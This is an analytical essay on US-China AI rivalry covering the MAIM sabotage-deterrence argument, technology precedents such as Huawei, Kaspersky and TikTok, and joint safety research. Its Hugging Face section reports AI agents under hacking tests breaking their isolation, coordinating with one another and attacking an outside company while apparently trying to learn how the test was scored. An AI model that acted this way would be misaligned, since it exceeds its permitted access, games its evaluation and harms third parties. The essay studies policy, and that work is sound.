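If one country seemed close to superintelligence, its rivals might decide that copying its work would take too long and try to stop it instead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that this threat could keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt had led the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI. Under what they called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, each state would hold back from building superintelligence because it expected the others to sabotage the attempt, first covertly, then with open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by bombing data centres. They said they were describing a situation that might soon exist, not recommending attacks.

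Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence could develop new weapons so quickly that even nuclear arsenals might not protect its rivals. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that any state could get so far ahead, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a few months could be decisive once AI systems did all the research on their successors, which they call an intelligence recursion. Nobody has seen one, so this is a forecast, but deterrence may work as long as governments believe it.

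The next premise is that rivals would not trust the leading state's promises. For example, a promise from Washington to use a superintelligence peacefully would not make Russia feel safe. Even allies would have reason to worry, since the state that built the system might lose control of it. This is the most convincing premise, because it requires no unusual hostility. But it may apply unevenly. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the House Select Committee on China that Chinese policymakers are not trying to achieve AGI. If Chan (2026) is right, American projects would be the main targets, and the United States would have less to gain from an arrangement that makes sabotage normal.

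Rivals would also need to know when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) objects that states can't reliably follow one another's progress. MIRI, a research institute that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, adds in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that AI takes over research gradually, so there may be no clear point at which a country has gone far enough to trigger sabotage. MIRI also finds the argument circular, because states are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but without inspections they can't tell when to carry out the threat.

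Hendrycks and Khoja reply that an intelligence recursion would probably take months or years and that a vague threshold can still deter. They point out that American generals have threatened a nuclear response to sufficiently destructive cyberattacks without specifying how destructive, and that no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid. But the threat did not stop the Chinese campaign Volt Typhoon from gaining access to American infrastructure. Similarly, an AI rival could prepare everything for a recursion without starting it, and then be able to begin within days.

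Sabotage must also be effective. Hendrycks and Khoja believe it would be, because the largest data centres are too big and produce too much heat to hide easily underground, most laboratories have poor security, and the supply of advanced chips is easy to disrupt. MIRI thinks sabotage would only cause delay. A developer can restart a damaged training run from an earlier saved copy, and even Stuxnet probably affected only 11 per cent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. In war games about superintelligence, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed the projects but did not stop them.

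The last premise is that fear of sabotage would persuade a state to hold back. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND object that a state which stops its programme loses much the same as one whose programme is sabotaged. Let V be the value of success, p the chance that sabotage stops the project and C any further harm that the saboteur inflicts. A state that compares the average outcomes will continue as long as

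(1 − p) × V > p × C

If the state loses only the project itself to sabotage, C is zero and continuing is always better. If V is 100 and sabotage succeeds 80 per cent of the time, the state prefers to stop only if C exceeds 25. The saboteur would therefore have to threaten something outside the AI project, such as a power station or a military base, which brings both countries closer to war. MIRI reaches a similar conclusion. Wasted investment counts towards C, which strengthens the case for MAIM, but a government that expects victory to bring lasting dominance may set V very high.

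Governments have been willing to sabotage other states' weapons programmes. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites the Allied attacks on Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and American cyber operations against those of Iran and North Korea. But none of these targets could retaliate on the scale that China or the United States could.

MAIM also conflicts with the advice to protect laboratories from spies, because stronger security makes a project harder to steal but also harder for rivals to watch or disrupt quietly. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to covert sabotage and cyberattacks, deterrence would depend entirely on the threat of missile attack. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to strengthen their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation.

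Other strategists would rather reduce the incentive for sabotage. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also emphasises resilience. A country that expected to survive a rival's breakthrough would have less reason to attack before it happened.

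Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence could lead to cooperation. States that can already disrupt each other's AI projects may come to prefer agreed inspections, because spying gives less certainty and sabotage is dangerous. If so, treating foreign AI as a threat could eventually produce the monitoring that an agreement on superintelligence would need. But the two governments would first have to avoid mistaking an accident for sabotage.

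### An accident that looks like an attack

The intrusion at Hugging Face shows how difficult that could be. OpenAI's agents attacked the company between 11 and 13 July 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not find that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

If the victim had been a Chinese ministry and Beijing had asked Washington for an explanation on 16 July, American officials could truthfully have said they knew of no such operation. But they would have said the same if they had ordered it, and Chinese officials might have decided the denial was a lie before OpenAI discovered the truth.

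The attack also looked organised. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated it in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills. About 1,200 of them were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored.

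An investigator who saw this interest in a scoring system might suspect that the intruders weren't ordinary spies. Even so, the suspicion might not be enough. Suppose that an analyst starts out 90 per cent sure that any intrusion by American AI agents is deliberate. The analyst then learns that the intruders ignored the ministry's secrets, and judges this to have a 10 per cent chance in a deliberate operation and a 60 per cent chance in an accident. The probability that the operation was deliberate is now

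(0.9 × 0.1) ÷ (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.6) = 0.6

The numbers are invented, but they show how a reasonable analyst could see evidence that favours an accident and still think an attack was more likely.

AI agents also entered a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in 2026. A similar intrusion by American AI agents at a Chinese health ministry would be easier to mistake for espionage than the one at Hugging Face. Health records can reveal which officials are seriously ill or have something to hide, so investigators would immediately see a motive, even if the agents had copied nothing. As a member of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, Australia can ask Washington in confidence about an American system, but China has no comparable relationship with the United States.

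What happens after a break-in can help to distinguish an attack from an accident, such as an AI agent straying out of a test. In one GTG-1002 intrusion, Claude created an account that let the hackers return, and Anthropic found signs that they had passed their access to other teams. After an accident, there are no intelligence officers waiting to use what the agent found. But the victim may not discover a handover for months, and the absence of one is only weak evidence of an accident, because states also gain access in advance and leave it unused.

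The best evidence is usually in the records of the company that ran the model. Anthropic could see GTG-1002's instructions to Claude, and OpenAI could examine its agents' instructions. A Chinese ministry would have to ask an American company for those records, then decide whether to believe them. The incident channel the two governments have since announced could speed up a warning, but only once the company knew its model was responsible.

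The risk would be greatest if the agents entered a Chinese laboratory that was training an advanced model. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that sabotage can deter even when the victim can't tell who carried it out, and that a limited early attack can show a rival that it has crossed a line. Chinese officials who expected sabotage could mistake an accidental intrusion for such a warning, even though no one in Washington had ordered it, and retaliate with a deliberate attack.

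## Earlier disputes and deals between rivals over technology

Governments faced suspect foreign technology long before they worried about AI. In recent years Western governments have ordered a Chinese company's equipment out of phone networks, banned a Russian antivirus program and made a Chinese company give up control of a video app. Yet the United States and China agreed in 2015 to limit one kind of hacking, and in the 1960s American officials encouraged the Soviet Union to put locks on its nuclear weapons. Officials saw a hostile state behind the danger in all five cases, so hostility alone can't explain why governments excluded the technology in some cases and made a deal in others.

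### Huawei and the inspectors in Banbury

American officials accused Huawei, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, of giving Beijing a way to spy on other countries' phone networks or shut them down. In 2020 they told reporters that Huawei could secretly use the access points that phone companies build for police wiretaps. They published no technical proof, and Huawei denied the accusation.

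Britain had chosen to inspect Huawei's equipment. Under an arrangement with the government, Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010. Huawei owned it, but the centre's permanent staff needed the same security clearance as British intelligence officers. The accountants Ernst & Young checked every year that Huawei's headquarters wasn't influencing their work. The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) chaired a board that supervised the arrangement, and a Huawei executive was deputy chair.

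The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* describes flaws that about 40 staff found when they evaluated 42 products in 2019. Many were basic, such as default passwords and memory errors that outsiders could reach over the network. Some flaws in Huawei's fixed-line equipment were so serious that phone companies had to take emergency measures, and Huawei's repair introduced another major fault. An attacker with enough access could have used such flaws to read traffic or stop part of a network from working. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre knew of no such attack in the country and did not believe that the Chinese state had caused the defects.

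The inspectors also had to prove that the code they read was the code running in British networks. Programmers write source code, and a build process turns it into the file that a machine runs. An error or tampering in that process can put things in the finished file that aren't in the source code. The centre therefore checked finished files against the source, and confirmed a match for eight builds. But each match took a special effort by Huawei. The company had also supplied five versions of one 5G base station to four phone companies, and the inspectors had to analyse each version separately.

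The HCSEC Oversight Board could give only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the risks from Huawei's equipment in the long term. It knew a good deal about the equipment already in use, but had no confidence that Huawei's next products would be better. The board had reached the same judgement a year earlier, when it reported no material progress.

Huawei fixed specific faults when the inspectors pressed it. One outdated operating system ran on a very large number of circuit boards in British networks. Huawei and the phone companies had updated or replaced 17 per cent of the boards by the end of 2019 and another 35 per cent by the end of 2020. A further 23 per cent had reached the end of their supported life, which left 25 per cent still to be dealt with. But the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) found no overall improvement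 in the quality of Huawei's engineering.

These findings did not lead directly to the ban. In January 2020 ministers were still willing to let Huawei supply parts of the 5G network under restrictions. In May the United States tightened its rules on chips made abroad with American technology, which forced Huawei to find other components. The NCSC feared it could no longer give enough assurance about some of the redesigned products, so in July the government announced that phone companies would have to remove Huawei equipment from Britain's 5G networks by 2027. They could buy from Ericsson and Nokia instead.

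American sanctions had already made the inspectors' work harder. The centre belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary, so the American trade blacklist covered it too, and it had trouble obtaining some of its testing tools. Huawei moved it into a separate company in November 2020 to keep it running. A government that relies on inspecting foreign AI could face the same problem if an ally's export controls forced changes to the product or cut off the inspectors' equipment.

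Open-weight AI models are in one respect easier to check than Huawei's base stations, because two governments can compare short digital fingerprints of their model files to see whether the files are identical. But matching files would not show how the developer made the model. To confirm that it came from the training data its developer describes, an inspector would have to repeat the training, which could cost millions and might still not produce an identical model.

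The Banbury centre is also a precedent for sharing safety findings with a suspected adversary. It normally reported flaws to Huawei's headquarters when it told the NCSC and the phone companies, so people with top-level British clearances were helping a Chinese company improve its products. If a flaw was serious enough to matter nationally, they could delay giving Huawei the details until Britain had protected itself, as they did in 2019. Governments that tested each other's AI models could adopt the same rule.

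### Kaspersky's offer to open its code

In September 2017 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove antivirus software made by Kaspersky, a Moscow company. An antivirus program can read almost every file on a computer, send suspicious ones to its maker and install updates several times a day. The department feared that the Russian state could exploit the software with or without Kaspersky's consent. It cited ties between Kaspersky officials and Russian intelligence, and Russian laws that could compel the company to help. Congress soon turned the order into law.

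The public evidence concerned a single disputed incident. American newspapers reported that Russian hackers had obtained secret hacking tools from the home computer of a National Security Agency worker who used Kaspersky's software. The company replied that its program had detected malicious software on an American computer in 2014 and sent the files to Kaspersky for analysis, as it was designed to do. Eugene Kaspersky, the founder, said he had ordered his staff to delete the files. The company had confirmed that an ordinary feature of its product carried American secrets to its servers, and disputed only what happened to them afterwards.

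In October 2017 Kaspersky offered to let outsiders examine its work. The following year it opened its first transparency centre in Zurich, where governments and customers could review its source code, updates and rules for detecting malicious files. It also moved the processing of European customers' data to Switzerland.

Visitors to Zurich could inspect Kaspersky's current program for a backdoor, but the inspection would not tell them how the company would respond if the Russian government gave it a secret order the following year. In March 2022, three weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, Germany's cybersecurity agency advised people to replace Kaspersky products because the Russian state had become more likely to use the company against Germany. The agency had not found new malicious code.

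The US Commerce Department banned sales of Kaspersky's antivirus software in June 2024 and gave the company until 29 September to stop supplying updates. Kaspersky had proposed that an independent party verify its products, but the department concluded that only a ban would deal with the risk. In September, many American customers found that their Kaspersky program had removed itself and installed UltraAV, another company's antivirus. Kaspersky had arranged the switch to keep its customers protected, but the switch also showed that an approved program can replace itself with a different one overnight.

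An online AI agent has similar powers if it can read a user's email, open files and run programs. A transparency centre would therefore be less reassuring about such an agent than about a model that a ministry runs offline. The order to remove DeepSeek in October 2026 closely resembles the Kaspersky order. DeepSeek would find it just as hard to answer the order by opening its code, because the complaint about Chinese law would remain.

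### TikTok, from the first order to the new owners

On 6 August 2020 Donald Trump ordered a ban on transactions with ByteDance, the Chinese owner of the video app TikTok, to take effect after 45 days. Eight days later he ordered ByteDance to sell its American business. Trump's administration argued that Beijing could use the app to collect data on Americans and influence what they watched. Federal judges blocked the ban, and Joe Biden withdrew the first order in June 2021.

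TikTok then proposed to contain the risk through a plan called Project Texas, under which the American company Oracle would store US users' data and examine the app's source code. The plan lost credibility in December 2022, when ByteDance admitted that employees had used TikTok data to try to find out which of its staff were talking to journalists. This was evidence of misuse, but the company's aim was to stop leaks. The US government later conceded in court that it had no specific intelligence that China had made TikTok manipulate content in the United States.

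Congress passed a law in April 2024 that would ban TikTok unless ByteDance gave up control by 19 January 2025. The Supreme Court upheld the law two days before the deadline, citing the danger to the data of about 170 million American users. TikTok went offline for several hours. Trump, who now wanted to save the app, returned to office on 20 January and repeatedly postponed enforcement.

ByteDance also needed China's permission to sell TikTok's algorithm, because China had placed recommendation algorithms under export control in August 2020. American and Chinese officials reached the outline of a deal in September 2025, during talks that also covered tariffs. On 22 January 2026 a new joint venture took over data, security and recommendations for TikTok's American app. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund, each hold 15 per cent. ByteDance keeps 19.9 per cent,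 just below the law's limit of 20, and other investors hold the rest.

ByteDance keeps the advertising and shopping businesses and licenses the algorithm to the venture, which is meant to retrain it on American users' data under Oracle's supervision. Critics doubt that this arrangement satisfies the law, which forbids cooperation with ByteDance on operating a recommendation algorithm. Supporters can reply that Americans now control US users' data and the version of the algorithm those users get.

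TikTok avoided exclusion even though Instagram and YouTube offered similar videos. Its users did not see those apps as equivalent, and a president who had once tried to ban TikTok came to value its audience. The losses from excluding it therefore seem to have mattered more than whether alternatives existed.

A similar arrangement could work for AI. A local company could run a foreign model under licence, keep the users' data and retrain the model. Open-weight models already allow this without a sale. But the developer's government may regard the technology as a national asset and block its export, as ByteDance's position illustrates.

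### A promise not to steal for business

In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the online theft of trade secrets to give its companies a commercial advantage. They did not promise to stop spying on each other's governments. Hackers whom American officials linked to China had recently taken the records of more than 21 million people from the US government's personnel office, and the accord would not have forbidden that theft.

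Treating China's hackers as a threat helped to produce the accord, which followed unusually detailed public accusations. In 2013 the security company Mandiant linked a Chinese army unit to break-ins at 141 organisations, and in 2014 American prosecutors charged five Chinese officers by name. By the summer of 2015 the Obama administration was preparing sanctions, which gave Xi a reason to settle the matter before his state visit.

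FireEye, the company that had bought Mandiant, reported in June 2016 that break-ins by groups it suspected of working from China had fallen by about 90 per cent in two years. But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the accord. The American indictments may have started it. Xi was also reorganising the army and punishing corruption, which could have stopped officers from hacking for private clients.

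Another possibility is that the hackers became harder to catch. Suppose they broke into 60 companies a month and investigators detected half of the break-ins:

60 × 0.5 = 30

If the hackers then improved their methods so that investigators detected only one in twenty, the count would fall by 90 per cent although the hacking had not changed:

60 × 0.05 = 3

These figures are invented. Many specialists believe that some of the work moved from the army to the Ministry of State Security's more skilful hackers. FireEye could count only what it and its clients detected. The accord probably contributed to the decline, though nobody can tell how much, since Chinese leaders had reason to avoid embarrassment after Xi gave his word.

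The improvement did not last. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said China had gone well beyond what the accord allowed. The following month US prosecutors charged two men with hacking companies that manage other companies' computer systems, and linked the men to China's Ministry of State Security. The United States and Britain accused China of breaking its promise, and China denied the accusation.

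The accord suggests that rivals can restrict a specific AI activity while continuing to spy on each other. The two governments could, for example, promise not to support the use of fraudulent accounts to copy models, without settling the wider argument about distillation. Anthropic traced such accounts without access to anything in China, so a victim could detect at least some violations. A promise not to train a dangerous model would be harder to check, because breaking it would leave no evidence on a victim's computers.

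### Locks for the other side's nuclear weapons

A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock built into a nuclear weapon that prevents anyone from arming it without a code. If the code has six digits and the lock disables the weapon after ten different wrong guesses, a thief's chance of finding the code is

10 ÷ 1,000,000 = 1 in 100,000

In June 1962 President John F. Kennedy ordered locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, some of which were on allied aircraft and missiles. Officials worried that a rogue officer, a terrorist or an ally might use a weapon without the president's permission.

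American officials also worried that an unauthorised Soviet nuclear launch could destroy an American city and start a war that neither government wanted. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, told a public conference in Michigan about controls to prevent unauthorised launches, partly to encourage the Soviet Union to adopt them. American scientists also raised the idea with Soviet colleagues.

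The accusation in this case was that the Soviet Union might lose control of its weapons. The Americans needed no public evidence of Soviet carelessness, because they had found weak controls in their own forces. Sharing the idea of locking weapons carried little risk, because a lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful, and Soviet engineers who knew that locks were possible could design their own. The Soviet Union did develop such controls, although outsiders find it hard to say how much American encouragement contributed.

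In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, studies why the United States did not always repeat this success. He argues that some technologies are harder to share than others. A speech was enough to convey the basic idea of a lock, but later locks were closely connected to the design of the warhead, and engineers needed practical know-how to build them. To pass that on, American experts would have had to work closely with foreign ones, and each side would have risked revealing how its weapons worked. Such work is easier if the experts have already spent years building trust.

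American and Russian weapons scientists had enough of this contact to cooperate on warhead safety from the mid-1990s, after the Soviet Union collapsed. The United States did not share advanced locks with China in the 1990s or with Pakistan after 2001. According to RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), the lack of earlier engagement was an obstacle in both cases, even though circumstances tended to favour sharing. American officials also feared that Pakistan would keep its weapons at higher readiness if it had better control over them. Pakistani officials reportedly worried that American locks might contain a hidden switch that would disable their weapons, much as the buyer of a phone network might suspect a backdoor.

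Hecker (2026) recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that the United States and China began working together on nuclear science, nuclear power and civil nuclear safety after their political opening in the early 1970s. China had started late and was eager to learn. From 1994, American and Chinese weapons laboratories also held exchanges on securing nuclear material and verifying arms control. Those exchanges ended in 1999, when a congressional committee chaired by Christopher Cox accused China of stealing American warhead designs.

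The exchanges ended even though nuclear material still needed protection, which is strong evidence that a threat framing can stop safety work. There is also evidence that cooperation can recover, since the two countries opened a centre for nuclear security outside Beijing in 2016. But NTI (2026), an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, reports that strategic competition has since derailed official engagement on nuclear security. Experts outside government still met at the centre in July 2026.

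RAND concludes that the United States should build relationships with Chinese AI specialists now because it may need them later. RAND considers risk-management protocols and incident reporting less risky subjects than technical research, which could make Chinese AI more capable as well as safer.

### What separated exclusion from a deal

The table compares the cases by four features and places AI in two rows. A foreign AI product resembles Huawei's equipment because a government can decide whether to allow it into the country. A rival's most advanced model, running in the rival's own data centres, is closer to a foreign nuclear weapon because purchasing rules cannot remove it.

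| Case | Can outsiders inspect it? | Is there a substitute? | Do both sides face the same accident? | Can one side help without revealing secrets? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | Largely, but not its future products | Yes, at a cost | Partly, since networks elsewhere can share a flaw | Usually; Britain reported flaws to the company |
| Kaspersky | Yes, until the next update | Yes, many | No | Yes; the company could reveal its code |
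| TikTok | Partly, through Oracle | Yes, but users resisted | No | Partly; the algorithm needed a licence |
| 2015 accord | No, though victims can investigate break-ins | None for the rival's restraint | No | Little help needed; each side only had to refrain |
| Nuclear locks | No | None for the rival's restraint | Yes | Yes for the idea, much less for advanced designs |
| A foreign AI product | Partly if its weights are open, barely if it runs online | Often | Sometimes, if others use the same model | Often, by reporting flaws |
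| A rival's most advanced AI | No, unless the rival allows it | None for the rival's restraint | Yes, if it escapes control | For some methods and warnings |

The factor that best fits the outcomes is whether a government had a tolerable substitute. Britain could buy other base stations and Americans could install another antivirus program, so excluding the foreign products gave their governments most of what they wanted. Exclusion could not stop Chinese hackers or secure a Soviet warhead, so American leaders had to persuade or pressure their rivals to behave differently. TikTok falls in between, since a ban was possible but would have angered millions of users.

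Inspection mattered less in these cases than its supporters might hope. Huawei and Kaspersky let outsiders examine their products and lost the markets anyway, while the nuclear locks spread without either side inspecting the other's. Inspection can show what a product does now, but it is less useful to a government that mainly fears what the maker's home state will order it to do later.

The shared risk of an accident mattered most for the locks on nuclear weapons, because it gave each government a reason to want the other to succeed in securing its weapons. Rivals share this interest only in part when it comes to AI. An American model that escaped could attack a Chinese hospital as easily as an American company, so Beijing has an interest in American safeguards. But officials in 1962 knew what a nuclear explosion would do, while governments still disagree about how much damage an escaped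 model could cause.

Rivals could share some AI safeguards without revealing sensitive information, as they can with encryption methods. In 1997 the US government invited cryptographers from around the world to design a new encryption standard, and after public testing it chose a design by two Belgians. The method could be public because the protection depended on a secret key. A technique for keeping an AI model under control could be shared in the same way only if it still worked when an adversary, or the model itself, knew about it.

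Five cases can't establish a rule, especially since they are famous and differ in many other ways. Huawei might have kept its business in Britain without American sanctions, and TikTok might have shut down in the United States under another president. But the cases do suggest that a government could sensibly ban a rival's AI from its ministries and still negotiate with that rival about models it can't ban.

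### Whether arms control is a misleading comparison

Zelikow and colleagues find the history of arms control instructive but consider it a poor template for AI. Governments built and owned nuclear weapons, but companies control advanced AI. A president who promised to limit a missile could order the army to comply. To keep a promise about AI, a president would need either legal power over several private developers or their consent.

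They also point out that earlier agreements depended on a shared understanding of what each side needed for its security and what inspectors could verify. Washington and Moscow took eighteen years to reach their first nuclear agreement, the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, and signed it only after the worst of the confrontation had passed. Governments may have less time if AI develops as quickly as many of its builders expect. The same writers think agreements that tried to include every country have a worse record, and they find the history of the biological and chemical weapons conventions discouraging.

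Their objection is strong against a treaty modelled on nuclear arms control but weaker against the example of the locks, because the Americans shared that idea without a treaty, inspections or any limit on the number of weapons. Zelikow and colleagues do accept some lessons from the nuclear age. They think that countries that supply AI hardware might form a group like the one that controls nuclear exports, and that China should be welcome in a broad version of the group if it created an AI safety institute. The most sensitive defence work would remain among close allies.

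Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, worked at the White House's National Security Council in 2021 and 2022. Her paper *National Security AI and the Hurdles to International Regulation* (2023) argues that rules for the AI that states use in defence and intelligence will develop as the rules for hostile cyber operations did. States guard both kinds of tool closely and find their dangers less tangible than those of nuclear weapons. The leading AI powers also see their positions as different from one another's, which she thinks was less true of the United States and the Soviet Union.

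In the Lieber Institute's *Year Ahead*, she drew five predictions from the history of hacking, with autonomous weapons as her main example:

- States will not reach a binding global agreement with new rules unless a major crisis occurs.
- They may agree in general terms on how existing international law applies, but will dispute the details.
- Close allies can set limits among themselves.
- The United States, Russia and China might keep autonomous tools out of a few very narrow areas, such as the command of nuclear weapons.
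- Governments will do most of the work alone, by publishing statements and indicting offenders.

Disputes over hacking had followed this course. A group of experts appointed by UN members agreed in 2013 that international law applies online. Another group added voluntary norms in 2015, but the next one failed to agree on a report in 2017. Meanwhile, the United States charged foreign hackers in its own courts. The accord between Obama and Xi was a narrow exception, negotiated under the threat of sanctions.

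Events in AI have mostly supported Deeks so far. In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, which is close to the narrow area she gave as an example. The public accusations against Chinese laboratories in September 2026 were the kind of one-sided action she expected. No binding global treaty on military AI exists, although it is debatable whether the world has yet had a crisis of the size she meant.

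Her comparison fits deliberate uses of AI better than accidents. A state that accepts a rule against hacking gives up something useful, so it is always tempted to cheat. No state gains when its own model escapes. Its officials may still hide the escape to avoid embarrassment or to conceal what the model can do. A rule requiring them to warn other governments would have to overcome those motives, but they could comply without giving up a weapon.

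## How the threat view limits joint work on misuse and misalignment

Joint research on AI safety requires more from rivals than a warning does, because scientists from both countries would share methods, results and perhaps computers. The argument's third premise, that the usual measures against a hostile actor (denial, secrecy and exclusion) hinder such research, is correct. How much they hinder it depends on what the scientists would study and how a government values its rival's gains.

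### Four ways that joint safety research can go wrong

Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and 20 co-authors examined the risks to a government of joint research on AI safety. They distinguish two kinds of cooperation. Governments coordinate when they pursue an agreed goal separately, for example by each imposing the same rule on its own companies. They collaborate when they do the work together, as the American and British safety institutes did when they tested an OpenAI model in 2024. Governments usually reveal much less information to each other when they coordinate than when they collaborate.

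The paper identifies four risks:

- The research may make AI more capable everywhere. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training rewards the kind they prefer. This made models safer, but it also made them more useful.
- The research may help the rival more, especially if one country is ahead and has more to teach.
- It may expose secrets outside AI. To estimate how much damage AI-run cyberattacks could do to a power grid, researchers would need to know the grid's weak points.
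- It may give the partner a chance to do harm, such as planting a backdoor in shared software.

The researchers then rated four areas of work against these risks.

| Area | Raises capabilities everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
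| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification means confirming a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it. It suits cooperation between rival countries because both sides can decide in advance what a check will reveal. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, countries let foreign aircraft photograph their territory, but only with sensors of an agreed resolution. An inspector counting chips in a data centre might still notice how the guards and alarms work. A partner who helps build the checking tool could also hide a flaw in it that later lets them fake compliance. McGurk and colleagues suggest publishing the tool's code and paying outsiders to find such flaws.

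Protocols are written procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident and a list of what a company must report about one. They are best suited to joint work because they mostly consist of common knowledge. The main danger is political, since countries sometimes use international standards to favour their own companies.

Evaluations are riskier because testers try to draw out a model's most dangerous abilities, and the techniques they use may also make the model better at ordinary work. For example, telling language models to "think step by step" improved their results on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some of their products. A good test of dangerous abilities also helps anyone who wants those abilities measure their progress. Shared infrastructure, such as a research computer, can be used for almost anything, including developing weapons. But a government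 that shares a computer with its rival can see some of what the rival does with it.

These ratings are expert judgements, and the paper deliberately leaves out how much good each kind of research would do. The omission matters most for protocols. If they contain only common knowledge, the two sides reveal little by sharing them but also learn little. Verification could be worth far more because an agreement to limit dangerous AI would depend on it, although many of the methods it needs are still at an early stage.

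### What a rival's gain costs

A government could accept all of these ratings and still refuse to cooperate because the rival would benefit too. Political scientists call this a concern with relative gains, meaning what a state gains compared with its rival. A simple formula shows how it works. The value of a joint project to one government is

S − pL − kG

where S is the gain in safety, p is the chance of a leak, L is what a leak would cost, G is the rival's gain and k is the weight that the government puts on that gain. If k is zero, the government doesn't care how well its rival does. If k is 1, it counts each unit the rival gains as a unit it has lost.

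As an illustration with invented numbers, let S be 10, p 0.2, L 20 and G 8. A government that is only slightly worried about its rival might set k at 0.25:

10 − (0.2 × 20) − (0.25 × 8) = 4

A government that sets k at 1 gets a different answer for the same project:

10 − (0.2 × 20) − (1 × 8) = −2

Taking part would still make the second government safer, with a net gain of 6. It refuses because its rival would gain 8, leaving it 2 behind. The decision changes when k reaches 0.75.

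A threat framing can quickly raise k, the weight a government gives to a rival's gains relative to its own. Donald Trump said in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI wins", according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter". An official who believes that has no reason to accept any project that helps China catch up, however much safer it would make Americans.

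An official who regards every Chinese laboratory as an arm of the state will expect a higher risk of leaks from working with one. China's intelligence law gives some grounds for that expectation. The threat view can also make leaks more likely, because if both governments declare a field vital to national security, their spies have more reason to target joint projects in it.

S can also fall. An agency that prioritizes hostile actors may place little value on preventing accidents, or doubt that its rival will apply the project's findings. The table shows the effect of each change, with L held at 20 and G at 8.

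| What changes | S | p | k | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 4 |
| Officials expect twice as many leaks | 10 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Officials put a lower value on safety | 6 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Officials count the rival's gain in full | 10 | 0.2 | 1 | −2 |
| Smaller changes to all three | 8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | −2 |

The last row may be the most realistic. Three moderately suspicious estimates are enough to make the project fail, just as it would if officials treated the rival's every gain as a loss.

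But fear of a rival can also be a selfish reason to want its technology to be safer. An American official who fears an escaped Chinese model has reason to want better safeguards in Chinese laboratories, just as officials in the 1960s had reason to want locks on Soviet nuclear weapons.

The makeup of G also matters. Suppose 6 of the rival's 8 units come from fewer laboratory accidents and only 2 from more capable AI. A government that fears only the more capable AI would subtract 2, even with k at 1, and the project would again be worth 4. Counting all 8 would treat safety improvements in Chinese laboratories as American losses. In practice the two parts are hard to separate, as the example of human feedback shows, so a cautious official may count all 8.

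The choice of project can make up for a hostile framing. Take a shared protocol with a safety gain of only 3, a leak probability of 0.05 and a gain to the rival of 1. Even with k at 1, its value is

3 − (0.05 × 20) − (1 × 1) = 1

A government that is right to refuse an ambitious project may still have reason to accept a modest one. But a joint project goes ahead only if both governments find it worthwhile.

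### Why a common enemy is easier to discuss than a faulty model

Since 2019 the Brookings Institution and Xiao Qian's centre at Tsinghua University have run unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts on AI and national security. Participants wrote essays about terrorists, criminals and other non-state groups that might misuse AI. Chan's *AI risks from non-state actors* proposes three measures. The two countries could agree on what their models should refuse to do, so that a terrorist rejected by an American model couldn't switch to a Chinese one. They could exchange information about people who try to misuse models. They could also set up a hotline, in case a group attacks one country and makes the attack seem to come from the other.

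In other fields, security officials already keep lists of suspects, exchange warnings and try to work out who is behind an attack. The two governments have worked together on terrorism, cybercrime and drugs, though only to a limited degree.

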